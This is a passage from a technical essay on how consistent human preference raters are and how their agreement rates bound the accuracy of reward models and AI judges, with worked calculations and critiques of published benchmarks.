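Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, also tested human consistency. Twenty graduate students compared answers to a sample of 50 questions, with every pair shown in both orders. The two verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of pairs when the answers came from six models of varying strength, and on 33.2% when one model had written all the answers. Feng and colleagues conclude that even qualified people struggle to keep their preferences consistent.

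However, they gave the two orders to different students so that nobody could repeat an earlier verdict from memory. The results, 85.5% and 66.8%, therefore measure agreement between people and don't directly show whether any one student would have chosen the same answer twice. Ignoring ties, the pair components are about 0.71 and 0.34, which fits the earlier evidence that closely matched responses lower agreement.

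The same problem affects their measure of contradictory rankings. For each question, they counted how many of the 30 verdicts would have to change to produce a consistent ranking of the six answers. The average was 2.2 for the easier set and 6.5 for the harder one. But people with stable tastes can produce contradictions when each judges a different pair. Suppose one student ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. If the first judges A against B, the second B against C, and the third C against A, their combined verdicts put A above B, B above C and C above A, even though each student is consistent.

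Measuring self-agreement properly need not cost much. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which questions whether preference labels reflect preferences at all, suggests repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In its example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. If self-agreement is 85%, 500 independent repeats would estimate it to within about 3 points, and the stable share to within 0.06. The paper also suggests using 15–20 repeats per annotator to flag unreliable individuals, but that is too few. With 20 repeats, the margin of error for a person whose true rate is 85% is about 16 points, so many ordinary annotators would look unreliable by chance.

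### Answers with no settled preference behind them

A low self-agreement rate shows that people change their answers, but not why. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on survey research for possible reasons. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. They seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway. Psychologists later found that people often form a preference only when someone asks for it, based on whatever considerations come to mind.

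From this work, Ghafouri and colleagues derive four types of annotation response. The last column follows from the variance model:

| Type | What lies behind the answer | Likely variance component |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | Occasion noise, unless the rater falls back on a fixed habit |
| Constructed preference | A judgment formed on the spot | Occasion noise if different considerations come to mind each time |
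| Measurement artifact | A misread task or a flawed interface | Any, depending on whether the fault recurs and who shares it |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps a weak one | Mostly pair if others share it, mostly rater by pair if they don't |

Repeat labels may not reveal some of these faults. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean supportive, both will repeat their choices. Their disagreement then counts as rater-by-pair variance, even though clearer instructions might remove it. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they read the criteria.

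They looked for the four types in PRISM, where participants rated language-model responses on a 100-point scale. They began with 136 cases in which one person had given scores at least 15 points apart after nearly identical prompts. Only 65 of these involved the same response. In the rest, the person may have liked one response better than the other. In 44 of the 65, the response also came from the same model, and the scores differed by an average of 35 points. One participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

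Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These counts don't measure how common inconsistency is, because the sample excluded people who gave a response nearly the same score twice. The classification also depended partly on the researchers' view of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, which is why they classed all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. A participant might still have found a greeting pleasant one day and tiresome another.

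In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Annotators who were more consistent than average gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the others. Filtering out the less consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

But the inconsistency score behind this filter compares a person's ratings of different prompts, not repeated ratings of the same prompt. It is the variance of their ratings across prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm, divided by the variance of randomly chosen sets of their ratings. Someone who rates five self-harm prompts 90, 70, 40, 20 and 10 because some are much more dangerous than others is scored as inconsistent, even if they would give the same ratings tomorrow. Giving all five prompts a 95 counts as consistent. Ratings near the top of the scale also have little room to vary, which could explain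 why the "consistent" annotators seem stricter.

The mixed model fitted by Ghafouri and colleagues supports this reading. The variance of the inconsistency score was 0.036 between themes and 0.008 between annotators, with a residual variance of 0.026. Themes account for about half of the total and annotators for only 11%. A simulation with panels of five annotators also gives reason for caution. The majority verdict differed from that of panels drawn from the whole group on 17 prompts when only the more consistent annotators were used, and on 11 when only the less consistent ones were used. Some reversals evidently come from changing the panel, since they occur whichever half is kept. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether their filter would improve a reward model.

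Their test of wording is closer to a repeated measurement. Annotators rated three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, and 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The average rating also fell, from 80 to 65, so annotators partly shared the reaction to the wording. In a preference dataset that shows everyone the same wording, a shared reaction would add to the pair component.

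Even when people rate exactly the same responses twice, the change in their ratings is a poor guide to whether their pairwise choices would change. Suppose a participant rates response A 80 and response B 60 on Monday, then 45 and 25 on Thursday. Both scores fall by 35 points, the average gap in the PRISM cases, but the participant prefers A on both days. If A instead goes from 72 to 70 and B from 70 to 73, both changes are well within the 15-point threshold, but the preference switches from A to B. PRISM's unstable ratings are therefore a reason to measure how often people repeat their own pairwise choices, but they can't be used to estimate that rate.

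### Working conditions that affect many raters at once

Momentary influences usually count as occasion noise, which averages out over enough raters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) considers influences that push many raters in the same direction. It suggests that people who work for long periods under stress or read distressing material may come to favour responses that offer immediate comfort and validation.

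In their model, a fraction f of the labels comes from raters in such a state, whose probability of picking the comforting response is higher by δ. This raises the overall probability of picking that response by f × δ. If f is 0.20 and δ is 0.15, raters pick the comforting response in an evenly matched pair 53% of the time instead of 50%, however many labels the developer collects. The fitted reward difference becomes ln(0.53/0.47) ≈ 0.12. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model then multiplies the odds of the comforting response by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the penalty's strength. With an illustrative λ of 0.1, the odds more than triple.

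This bias would have little effect on the variance components. A 53% preference is a universe score of 0.06, which adds only 0.06² = 0.0036 to the pair component. Repeat judgments would not reveal the bias either if the raters were under the same strain on both occasions. To detect it, a developer would need the same people to judge the same pairs when rested and after a long session of distressing prompts.

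Shared conditions could also make the labels less informative than the same number of independent labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, would provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. They assume this correlation, since nobody has measured it among preference raters.

The evidence for the hypothesis is indirect. Reports of psychological strain come mainly from content moderators and safety labellers, who see violent and abusive material. Some of them may also do preference work for the same vendors, and preference raters can also encounter distressing prompts, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is no direct evidence of such shifts in preference raters. Their clearest prediction is that raters should favour validating responses more as they see more distressing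 content. Only companies have the records needed to check this. Outsiders could test whether released models are especially comforting on prompts about grief or loneliness, but that would be weak evidence because a company might have trained its model to behave that way on purpose.

### Tastes, mistakes and several acceptable answers

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues make the strongest claim that disagreement reflects taste. They attribute most disagreements to individual preferences rather than annotator errors, and say that more than 75% are influenced by factors such as length, complexity or an unclear request. Their ten categories of disagreement also include several kinds of refusal. In 20% of the MultiPref examples, both responses were refusals, and annotators may have differed over which was better phrased. In another 5%, one response complied and the other refused.

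Because the researchers inferred these causes of disagreement from the responses, they could not count careless choices. Their "errors" category covers the language model's mistakes, not the raters'. The researchers also agreed only moderately about the causes, with a kappa of about 0.59 for each dataset. Their results make it plausible that stable differences in taste explain the disagreement on many pairs, but they did not measure those differences.

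Existing labels can sometimes give a lower bound on the variance from stable taste, if developers recorded which rater gave each label. A rater who prefers short answers should choose them on other pairs too. Suppose half the raters pick the longer response 80% of the time and the other half pick it 20% of the time. With +1 for the longer response and −1 for the shorter one, their averages are +0.6 and −0.6, and the variance between raters is 0.36. The rater-by-pair component under random coding must be at least that large. This method misses tastes that don't follow the chosen feature, such as one person's dislike of a particular joke, which can only be detected by showing the rater the same pair again.

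Chew and colleagues compared two definitions of error in the dataset where four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another. The annotators wrote reasons for their labels, and two months later they reviewed all the labels and reasons without knowing who had written them. A label was an error under the shared definition if it departed from the consensus, and under the individual definition only if the annotator later rejected their own label and reason.

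The choice of definition changed the results considerably. When the models' baseline odds are converted to probabilities, a typical annotator departed from the consensus on about 18% of typical items but rejected their own work on only about 7%. On ambiguous items, annotators had nine times the odds of departing from the consensus, but about a third lower odds of rejecting their own work.

Some of the ninefold increase results from how Chew and colleagues identified ambiguous items, which was partly from the annotation patterns. The 7% is also not a self-agreement rate, because accepting an old reason as sensible is easier than choosing the same label again from scratch, and an annotator may accept reasons for two different labels. There were only four annotators, so the balance could be quite different in another group.

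To decide which definition suits a task, they propose having annotators judge one another's reasons. If acceptance depends mostly on the item, the annotators probably share a standard and find some items hard. If it depends mostly on who wrote the reason, or on particular combinations of writer and judge, they probably have different standards. A developer could do the same with preference labels by asking raters for a one-sentence explanation and later having other raters judge it.

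A rater may also think that both responses are acceptable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call a rating task indeterminate when it has more than one correct answer. In their model, each rater has a stable set of options they would endorse after careful thought, but lapses of attention and the forced choice obscure that set.

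A forced choice between A and B can hide how many raters would accept either. Suppose that in one population, 70% of raters accept only A and 30% accept only B. In another, 40% accept only A, 10% accept only B, and 50% accept either, choosing A 60% of the time when they have to pick. Without lapses of attention, A wins 70% of the labels in both populations, since 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.70 in the second. Asking each rater the same question twice would distinguish the populations, because self-agreement is 100% in the first and 0.50 + 0.50 × (0.60² + 0.40²) = 76% in the second.

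Half the raters in the second population have a stable opinion, that either response is acceptable, but repeated ratings alone would make them look unreliable. Guerdan and colleagues suggest identifying such raters by asking them to mark every option they consider reasonable. In an experiment on toxic comments, the AI judge selected by a standard validation method performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several correct answers.

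Their model assumes that all raters lapse at the same rate and choose between acceptable options in the same way. Real raters probably differ in both. Asking raters which options are acceptable on pairs they will see again would help check these assumptions and show whether their sets of acceptable options are stable.

### Whether disagreement should count as error

Many researchers object to treating disagreement as error. If 60 raters prefer a frank answer and 40 prefer a gentle one, a majority vote records only that the frank answer is better. A reward model trained on that label learns to score frankness higher, and the 40 raters have no influence. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models often predicted a clear winner on pairs of answers that had divided raters, even when the models were trained on every individual label instead of the majority label.

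Ghafouri and colleagues raise the opposite concern. Methods that represent diverse preferences or adapt to each person assume that the labels reflect preferences. If each of 100 raters would pick A 95% of the time, about five will dissent on any given pair, but they will be a different five each time. A developer who treats them as a minority with its own values will fit personalized models to noise.

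Both concerns are legitimate, and the variance model accommodates them because what counts as error depends on the prediction target. Suppose the variance components are 0.46 for pairs, 0.24 for rater by pair and 0.30 for occasion noise, as in the earlier illustration. If the developer wants to predict the average rater, 0.46 is signal and 0.54 is error. If the target is a particular rater, that person's stable tastes also count as signal, so signal rises to 0.70 and error falls to 0.30. A personalised model could therefore have a higher accuracy ceiling than a shared one, provided it can learn those tastes. Chew and colleagues' shared and individual definitions make the same distinction.

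This reply defines "error" for a calculation, but it doesn't establish which target a developer should choose. Predicting the average rater's judgment may be reasonable for the clarity of a recipe but hard to defend for advice about religion, where a small group may hold firm, considered views that differ from everyone else's.

The average also depends on who rates. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite research showing that datasets and models in language processing align disproportionately with Western, white, college-educated and younger people. If a group makes up 10% of a product's users but 2% of its raters, its shared tastes get a fifth of the weight they would get in an average over users.

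The distinction also affects how developers should screen raters. Suppose that on a set of political pairs, 95 raters always pick one side and five always pick the other. The pair component is (0.95 − 0.05)² = 0.81, and the remaining 0.19 is rater by pair. If the developer removes people who often disagree with the majority, the five are dropped and agreement becomes perfect, but the remaining raters are no more careful than before. Screening on self-agreement would keep all 100. It would still need to allow for hard cases, because a thoughtful rater who is torn between two good answers may also change their mind.

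## Deriving the accuracy ceiling from agreement

Once a developer has chosen whose judgment to predict, disagreement among raters limits how accurate the predictions can be. The limit depends on p, the probability that a randomly drawn rater picks the first response of a pair. If raters always make the same choice when shown the same pair again, p is the share of raters who prefer the first response.

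### The best prediction of one rater's label

Suppose p is 0.70 for some pair, and a predictor has to guess the next rater's label. Guessing the first response is right 70% of the time, guessing the second is right 30% of the time, and any mixture of the two falls in between. The best possible accuracy on a pair is therefore the larger of p and 1 − p. Averaging over all pairs, written as E[...], gives

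accuracy ceiling = E[max(p, 1 − p)].

If 70% of raters prefer one response in a pair, the best predictor always picks that response and matches a random rater's label 70% of the time. A second rater matches it only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, because their own tastes and mistakes sometimes lead them to pick the other response.

The universe score u is 2p − 1, so the larger of p and 1 − p equals (1 + |u|)/2, where |u| is the score without its sign. The two quantities can then be written in the same form:

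accuracy ceiling = (1 + E|u|)/2
inter-rater agreement a = (1 + E[u²])/2.

The ceiling depends on the average size of the universe scores, while agreement depends on their average square. Two datasets can have the same average square but different average sizes, so agreement alone doesn't determine the ceiling.

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) uses the same expression for emotion labels and stresses that the ceiling depends on the particular group of annotators, their guidelines, the information they could see and the labels they could choose from. A reward model could beat the ceiling if it had information beyond the prompt and the responses, such as who was rating. The formula also needs the true p, and estimating p from the observed share in a few labels makes the ceiling look higher than it is.

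A reward model may be unable to reach the ceiling even with perfect training, because it gives each response a single score. Suppose a third of raters rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so the ceiling is 67% on each pair. But no set of scores can put A above B, B above C, and C above A. A reward model therefore has to side with the minority on at least one pair, and its accuracy is at most (67% + 67% + 33%)/3 = 56%. This problem doesn't arise when there is only one pair per prompt.

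### Bounds from the agreement rate

Both bounds follow from simple facts about squares. Since |u| is never more than 1, squaring it can't make it larger, so E|u| is at least E[u²] and the ceiling is at least a. And the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so E|u| is at most √E[u²], which is √(2a − 1). Together,

a ≤ accuracy ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1))/2.

For a = 0.73, the square root is √0.46 = 0.678, so the ceiling is between 73% and 83.9%. Each end of this range has a population of response pairs that reaches it:

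| | All-or-nothing population | 84–16 population |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 46% unanimous, 54% split evenly | Every pair splits raters about 84 to 16 |
| Agreement | 0.46 × 1 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.73 | 0.839² + 0.161² = 0.73 |
| Accuracy ceiling | 0.46 × 1 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 73% | 83.9% |

In the all-or-nothing population, the best predictor is no better than a human rater at predicting another rater's label. Both are always right on the unanimous pairs and right half the time on the even splits, which have no majority choice. In the 84–16 population, every pair has a majority choice, and each rater departs from it 16% of the time. Two raters disagree when exactly one of them departs, which happens on 27% of pairs. A predictor that always names the majority choice is wrong only when the rater it is predicting departs, so it is wrong on 16% of pairs.

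Real datasets will be somewhere in between, since some pairs are easy and others are close. A developer can narrow the range by measuring agreement separately for different kinds of prompt. In the earlier example, half the prompts were factual questions with a pair component of 0.80, and half asked for poems with a pair component of 0.12. The upper bounds are (1 + √0.80)/2 = 94.7% for the questions and (1 + √0.12)/2 = 67.3% for the poems. Their average is 81.0%, almost three points below the 83.9% bound for the pooled data. The lower bound doesn't change, because it is the average agreement.

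### The Cover–Hart inequality

These bounds are familiar from a different setting in pattern recognition. Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest neighbor pattern classification*, studied a method that classifies a new case by copying the label of the most similar case in the training data. They compared its error rate with the Bayes error, the lowest error any method could achieve.

With unlimited training data, the nearest neighbour becomes so similar to the new case that its label is like a second draw from the same probabilities. The two draws differ with probability 2p(1 − p). For preference labels, copying the neighbour corresponds to copying another rater's label on the same pair. The error of the nearest-neighbour method is then the disagreement rate, 1 − a, and the Bayes error R* is 1 minus the accuracy ceiling. For two classes, the Cover–Hart inequality is

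R* ≤ 1 − a ≤ 2R*(1 − R*).

The left half implies that the ceiling is at least a. Solving the right half for R* gives an upper bound on the ceiling of (1 + √(2a − 1))/2. Cover and Hart describe their bounds as the tightest possible, and the two populations in the table show why a alone cannot give tighter ones.

People often remember the result in a simpler form, that the nearest-neighbour error is at most twice the Bayes error. If raters disagree on 27% of pairs, this form implies that the best predictor has an error of at least 13.5%, and so an accuracy of at most 86.5%. The full inequality lowers this ceiling to 83.9%.

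Cover and Hart assumed conditions on the distribution of cases to ensure that close neighbours have a similar p. Devroye (1981) proved the result without these conditions in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*. Preference labels don't need them because the second rater judges the same pair.

A variant of the method copies the majority label of several neighbours, and its error falls towards the Bayes error as the number of neighbours grows. The equivalent here is to predict one rater's label from the majority label of several others. In the 84–16 population, one rater's label matches another's 73% of the time, and the majority label of three raters matches a fourth's 79% of the time. Accuracy approaches 83.9% as the number of raters in the majority vote grows. In the all-or-nothing population, it stays at 73% regardless of the number of raters.

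### The normal model

To get a single figure, a developer has to assume something about how p varies between pairs. The probit model from the section on variance components does this by assuming that every part of a rater's hidden leaning is normally distributed.

If ρ is the pair term's share of the variance in leanings, two raters' leanings have correlation ρ, and they agree with probability

a = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

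The best predictor knows the pair term and nothing else, so it names whichever response the pair term favours. The pair term's correlation with one rater's leaning is √ρ, which is higher than ρ because only one side of the comparison now contains personal taste and error. The same arcsine formula, with √ρ in place of ρ, gives the probability that the prediction matches the label:

accuracy ceiling = 1/2 + arcsin(√ρ)/π.

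For a = 0.73, ρ is 0.66 and √ρ is 0.81. The arcsine of 0.81 is about 54.4°, so the ceiling is 0.5 + 54.4/180, or 80.2%.

| Agreement | Lower bound | Normal model | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 63% | 72% | 75.5% |
| 0.73 | 73% | 80% | 83.9% |
| 0.81 | 81% | 86% | 89.4% |

The three rows are close to the published agreement rates for Anthropic's data, InstructGPT and MT-Bench. The first row is only a rough guide, because Anthropic's rate compares researchers with crowdworkers.

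The formulas are easy to check by hand in one case. If all values of p from 0 to 1 are equally common, the average of p² + (1 − p)² is 2/3 and the average of the larger share is 3/4. This is the normal model with ρ = 0.5, for which the formulas give the same values.

The square root also appears in ordinary test scores. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 trained raters scored the same 140 speech samples from language learners. Two raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.39. An individual rater's correlation with the average of all 80 was 0.57 to 0.62, depending on the criterion, and the top of that range matches √0.39, which is 0.62. The average of 80 raters is very close to a universe score, so an automated scorer could correlate with it at up to 0.99.

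The normal model is less reliable when a dataset mixes very different kinds of pairs. It gives ceilings of 92.9% for the factual questions and 64.2% for the poems, which average 78.6%, but it gives 80.2% when applied to the pooled agreement of 0.73. The mixture has more near-unanimous pairs and more close ones than a single normal distribution would, which makes it more like the all-or-nothing population.

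### Predicting a majority vote

Many test sets have several labels per pair, and the developer counts only the majority choice as correct. Let q be the larger of p and 1 − p. The majority of three independent raters takes the more popular side if all three pick it or exactly two do, which has probability

q³ + 3q²(1 − q).

For an odd number of raters k, the formula adds up the binomial probabilities that more than k/2 of them pick the popular side. The best predictor still names that side on every pair, so the ceiling is the average of this probability over pairs. With a = 0.73, the results are:

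| What the predictor has to match | All-or-nothing population | Normal model | 84–16 population |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 73% | 80.2% | 83.9% |
| Majority of three | 73% | 85.8% | 93.1% |
| Majority of five | 73% | 88.4% | 96.8% |
| Majority of all raters | 73% | 100% | 100% |

Voting removes much of the error on pairs where raters clearly favour one response. But on an evenly split pair, the majority of three or five raters is as unpredictable as a single label. (When all raters vote, an even split is an exact tie, and in the table a coin toss settles it.) The two populations again give the lowest and highest ceilings, so 73% agreement is compatible with any ceiling from 73% to 93% against a majority of three, a range almost twice as wide as for a single label.

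Three labels per pair don't narrow this range. In both populations, three raters are unanimous on 59.5% of pairs, because the unanimous share for three votes is always (3a − 1)/2. A fourth rater makes it possible to tell the populations apart, because two-against-two splits occur on 11% of pairs in the 84–16 population and 20% in the all-or-nothing population. A developer who wants to know which ceiling applies therefore needs at least four labels on a sample of pairs.

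The choice of target also affects comparisons between models and people. *SpeechCritic* (2026), which evaluates an AI judge of speech quality, scores one randomly chosen rater from each panel against the whole panel's verdict. It presents the result as a reference for interpreting accuracy, not a strict upper bound. The rater's own vote counts toward the verdict, which raises the score. With three raters and two options, the rater always matches the verdict on unanimous pairs and matches it two times in three on the others, for an average of (1 + a)/2. At a = 0.73 this is 86.5%, slightly above the 85.8% that a perfect predictor would reach under the normal model, so a perfect reward model could look worse than an ordinary rater.

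*NegT2IBench* (2026) instead puts the human at a disadvantage. Three people labelled each of 600 generated images, and the benchmark compares each annotator with the majority of the other two but compares automated evaluators with the majority of all three. The paper warns that an evaluator that scores higher than the annotators is not necessarily more reliable than a person. The disadvantage can be large. For a choice between two responses, the majority label of two raters, with ties broken by coin toss, is no easier to predict than one rater's label, so a human would score 73% on average while a perfect predictor could score up to 93%.

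For a fair test, the developer needs to score both the model and a fourth rater from outside the panel against the same three-person majority. The fourth rater's expected score is between 73% and 79%.

One rater's apparent advantage over another often becomes much smaller when both are compared with the same kind of label. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and an AI judge scored 168 images. The judge's weighted kappa was 0.729 against the majority of the four people, while the average between two people was 0.531. Against each person separately, the judge's kappas were 0.532 to 0.581, so most of the difference came from replacing an individual's labels with a majority. The judge's correlation with the mean of the four people's scores was 0.698, while each person's correlation with the mean of the other three was 0.587 to 0.657. This comparison also favours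 the judge, because a mean of four people's scores is more reliable than a mean of three, but probably by only about 3%.

### Predicting a known rater

A personalised reward model has a different ceiling because it knows who is rating. On each pair it can name the response that this rater usually picks. If m is the rater's average label on the pair, the best accuracy is (1 + |m|)/2. Self-agreement s depends on the average of m² in the same way that inter-rater agreement depends on the average of u², so the earlier argument applies without change:

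s ≤ accuracy ceiling for a known rater ≤ (1 + √(2s − 1))/2.

With s = 0.85, the square root is √0.70 = 0.837 and the ceiling is between 85% and 91.8%. The normal model gives 89.3%, compared with 80.2% for a shared model when a = 0.73, so personalization could add at most about nine points under the normal model. To gain all nine, the developer would have to learn every stable taste of every rater, including dislikes that show up on only one pair.

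How much a model gains from knowing who is rating depends on why the raters disagree. On the pair where seven raters in ten choose the first response, a shared model's ceiling is 70%. If each rater always repeats their choice, a model that knows the raters perfectly could be right every time. If each rater instead has a 70% chance of picking the first response, knowing who is rating doesn't help.

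When s is high enough, the accuracy ceiling for a known rater must be higher than the ceiling for a shared model. At s = 0.85 and a = 0.73, the lower bound for a known rater (85%) is above the upper bound for a shared model (83.9%). This would not be true for a less consistent group. Taken at face value, the 68% self-agreement of the ten ChatGPT users in the earlier repeat test puts the ceiling for a model of those individuals between 68% and 80%, though ties may have lowered their self-agreement.

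Like inter-rater agreement, a rater's self-agreement is not a ceiling on model accuracy. The rater's earlier answer may itself be a lapse, which a model that has learned the rater's usual choice would not repeat.

### The claim that agreement is the ceiling

Researchers have often treated inter-rater agreement as the highest accuracy a model can reach. Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016), in *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, made this their main hypothesis. They analysed more than 1.6 million posts in 13 European languages that people had labelled as negative, neutral or positive, with about 15% labelled twice. They trained classifiers on increasing amounts of data and scored both the classifiers and the annotators with Krippendorff's alpha to compare them.

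Several results fitted the hypothesis. The English classifier improved from 0.42 to 0.52 as the training data grew but stayed below the annotators' agreement of 0.61. The Polish classifier levelled off at 0.54, just under the annotators' 0.57. Mozetič and his colleagues concluded that labelling more data isn't worthwhile once a classifier's score is close to the annotators' agreement, at least until people start posting about new topics.

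Other classifiers in the same paper exceeded the agreement between annotators. The Bulgarian classifier reached an alpha of 0.378, compared with 0.367 for the annotators, and a classifier for posts about the stock market slightly exceeded the annotators' 0.438. The Polish and Slovenian classifiers also exceeded the annotators' agreement on a second measure. The paper attributes the Bulgarian result to agreement too low to be informative and notes that few of the stock market posts had two labels. Sampling error could explain gaps this small, but these results need no special explanation, because a classifier that predicts the majority label well enough should exceed the agreement rate.

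Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested the claim by simulation. Two simulated annotators labelled items with a single feature x, drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each annotator gave the positive label with probability σ(x), where σ is the logistic function used in the Bradley–Terry formula. Each labelled half of the 1,000 training items, and both labelled the 100 test items. A logistic regression trained on the combined labels then predicted the test labels.

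Over 100 runs, the annotators' average kappa with each other was 0.16, while the model's average kappa with the annotators was 0.35, more than twice as high. When both labels are equally common, the formulas above give an expected kappa of E[u²] for two annotators and E|u| for the best predictor, which are 0.17 and 0.35 for this distribution of x. The model therefore performed about as well as any predictor could.

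In a second, more realistic set of simulations, Richie and colleagues made the annotators more consistent, gave them different thresholds for a positive label, hid from the model a second feature that the annotators used, and in some runs added randomness to the model's predictions. In most of the 54 combinations, the model still agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other. Its advantage grew when the annotators had different thresholds, because the model learned a threshold between the two and so was closer to each annotator than they were to each other. Every exception involved the hidden feature, and all but one also involved random predictions. The model came out ahead in one combination that Richie and colleagues consider realistic, with a kappa of 0.61 between annotators and a hidden feature of moderate importance.

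These simulations disprove the claim that no model can exceed the agreement rate, but the simulated tasks are far simpler than judging two chatbot responses, so a real reward model may not exceed it. An earlier review, which Richie and colleagues cite, found 20 systems in six papers that exceeded agreement on real data.

Richie and colleagues suggest that the belief lasted partly because older models missed much of the information annotators used, so the models' accuracy usually fell short of agreement. Agreement and accuracy were also correlated at 0.48 across runs of the first simulation, so low agreement predicts low accuracy even though it doesn't cap accuracy.

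Because of this belief, researchers have stopped using datasets once models reached the agreement rate, and have paid annotators to make new ones. The belief can also make a mediocre model look as good as the labels allow. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three experts compare each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. The experts agreed 71.4% of the time, which the paper calls "a practical upper bound" for models trained on the labels. Its best model scored 65.7%, and the paper concludes that the remaining error is mostly due to ambiguous pairs rather than limits of the model.

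However, the correct answer in that dataset is the majority choice of the three experts. With agreement of 71.4%, the ceiling against a majority of three could be anywhere from 71.4% to 92.1%, and it is 84.7% under the normal model. If the ceiling is 84.7%, the evaluated model covered 15.7 of the 34.7 points between chance and the ceiling. That is less than half, compared with almost three quarters under the paper's assumption.

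Earlier researchers had suggested an accuracy ceiling near 90% for a public set of brain recordings labelled normal or abnormal, based on how often experts agree in routine practice. In *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification*, Zhu, Kandasamy and colleagues (2024) raised the best accuracy from 89.8% to 99.0%. They point out that a panel had agreed on each label and that the curators had selected the recordings, so agreement between individual experts was the wrong comparison. On a larger set with labels taken from ordinary clinical reports, their best accuracy was about 87%. They describe this as close to the ceiling because experts agree on 82–88% of such recordings, but that rate of agreement implies an upper bound of 90–94% on accuracy, so there may still be room for improvement.

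The upper bound can also show that an agreement rate is too low to be right. *ReFigBench* (2026) had people compare pairs of PowerPoint slides that AI agents had made from scientific figures. An AI judge matched 72.4% of the 2,990 choices that weren't ties, while two people agreed on only 59.1% of the 154 pairs with more than one annotator. It isn't surprising that the judge beat the human rate, but agreement of 59.1% implies a ceiling of at most (1 + √0.182)/2 = 71.3%, slightly below the judge's score.

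The judge's results imply a higher agreement rate than 59.1%. On the 1,258 choices where its scores for the two slides differed by more than ten points, it matched people 87.0% of the time. The average |u| on those pairs must therefore be at least 2 × 0.87 − 1 = 0.74, and the average u² at least 0.74² ≈ 0.55. Repeating this for the smaller score differences and averaging over the whole set gives a pair component of at least 0.28, so two people who both express a preference should agree at least 64% of the time. With 154 pairs, the 95% interval around 59.1% runs from about 51% to 67%, so chance could explain the difference. Ties could also explain it if the 59.1% counts a tie against a choice as a disagreement.

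## Comparing reward models with an estimated ceiling

### Why small panels give ceilings that are too high

The accuracy ceiling depends on the share of all raters who would pick the more popular response in each pair. Developers don't know this share, and the share in the panel that labelled the pair is an imperfect substitute. If four of five panel raters chose A, using the panel's share would give a ceiling of 80% for that pair, and averaging over pairs would give a ceiling for the dataset.

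This estimate is too high, as an extreme case makes clear. If raters choose by tossing coins, no predictor can match more than 50% of their labels in the long run. But five coin tosses never split evenly. Of the 32 equally likely outcomes, 20 split 3–2, ten split 4–1 and two split 5–0, so the average majority share is

(20 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.8 + 2 × 1.0) / 32 = 0.6875.

If five raters label each comparison by tossing a coin, the majority share averages 68.75%. A developer who used this share as the ceiling would set it too high, because nobody can predict coin tosses with more than 50% accuracy on average. The majority side is identified after the votes are counted, but a predictor has to choose before seeing them. Larger panels reduce the error slowly, with the average share falling from 75% for three raters to 65.6% for seven and 60.5% for fifteen.

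The bias is largest on close pairs. In the 84–16 population described earlier, panels of five would give an average majority share of 84.7%, slightly above the true ceiling of 83.9%. In the all-or-nothing population, the average would be 83.1%, ten points above the true ceiling of 73%. The two populations differ by less than two points on this measure, although their true ceilings are 11 points apart.

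### Designers comparing generated images

*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset of ten professional designers' choices between posters, logos and other designs from four image generators. For each choice, a designer saw two designs for the same prompt and picked the better one without knowing which generator had made which. Five designers judged aesthetic criteria such as colour harmony, and the other five judged how well the designs followed a written description. Each of the nine criteria had its own 80 prompts, and four designs per prompt make six pairs, so the dataset has 9 × 80 × 6 = 4,320 pairs with five votes each.

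The designers split 5–0 on 17.3% of pairs, 4–1 on 36.1% and 3–2 on 46.6%. From these shares, Zhu and colleagues calculate a "single-rater ceiling" of

0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.6 = 0.741.

The paper describes this as a leave-one-out figure, meaning how often one designer agrees with the majority of the other four. But its formula divides the larger vote count by five, which includes each designer's own vote when determining the majority.

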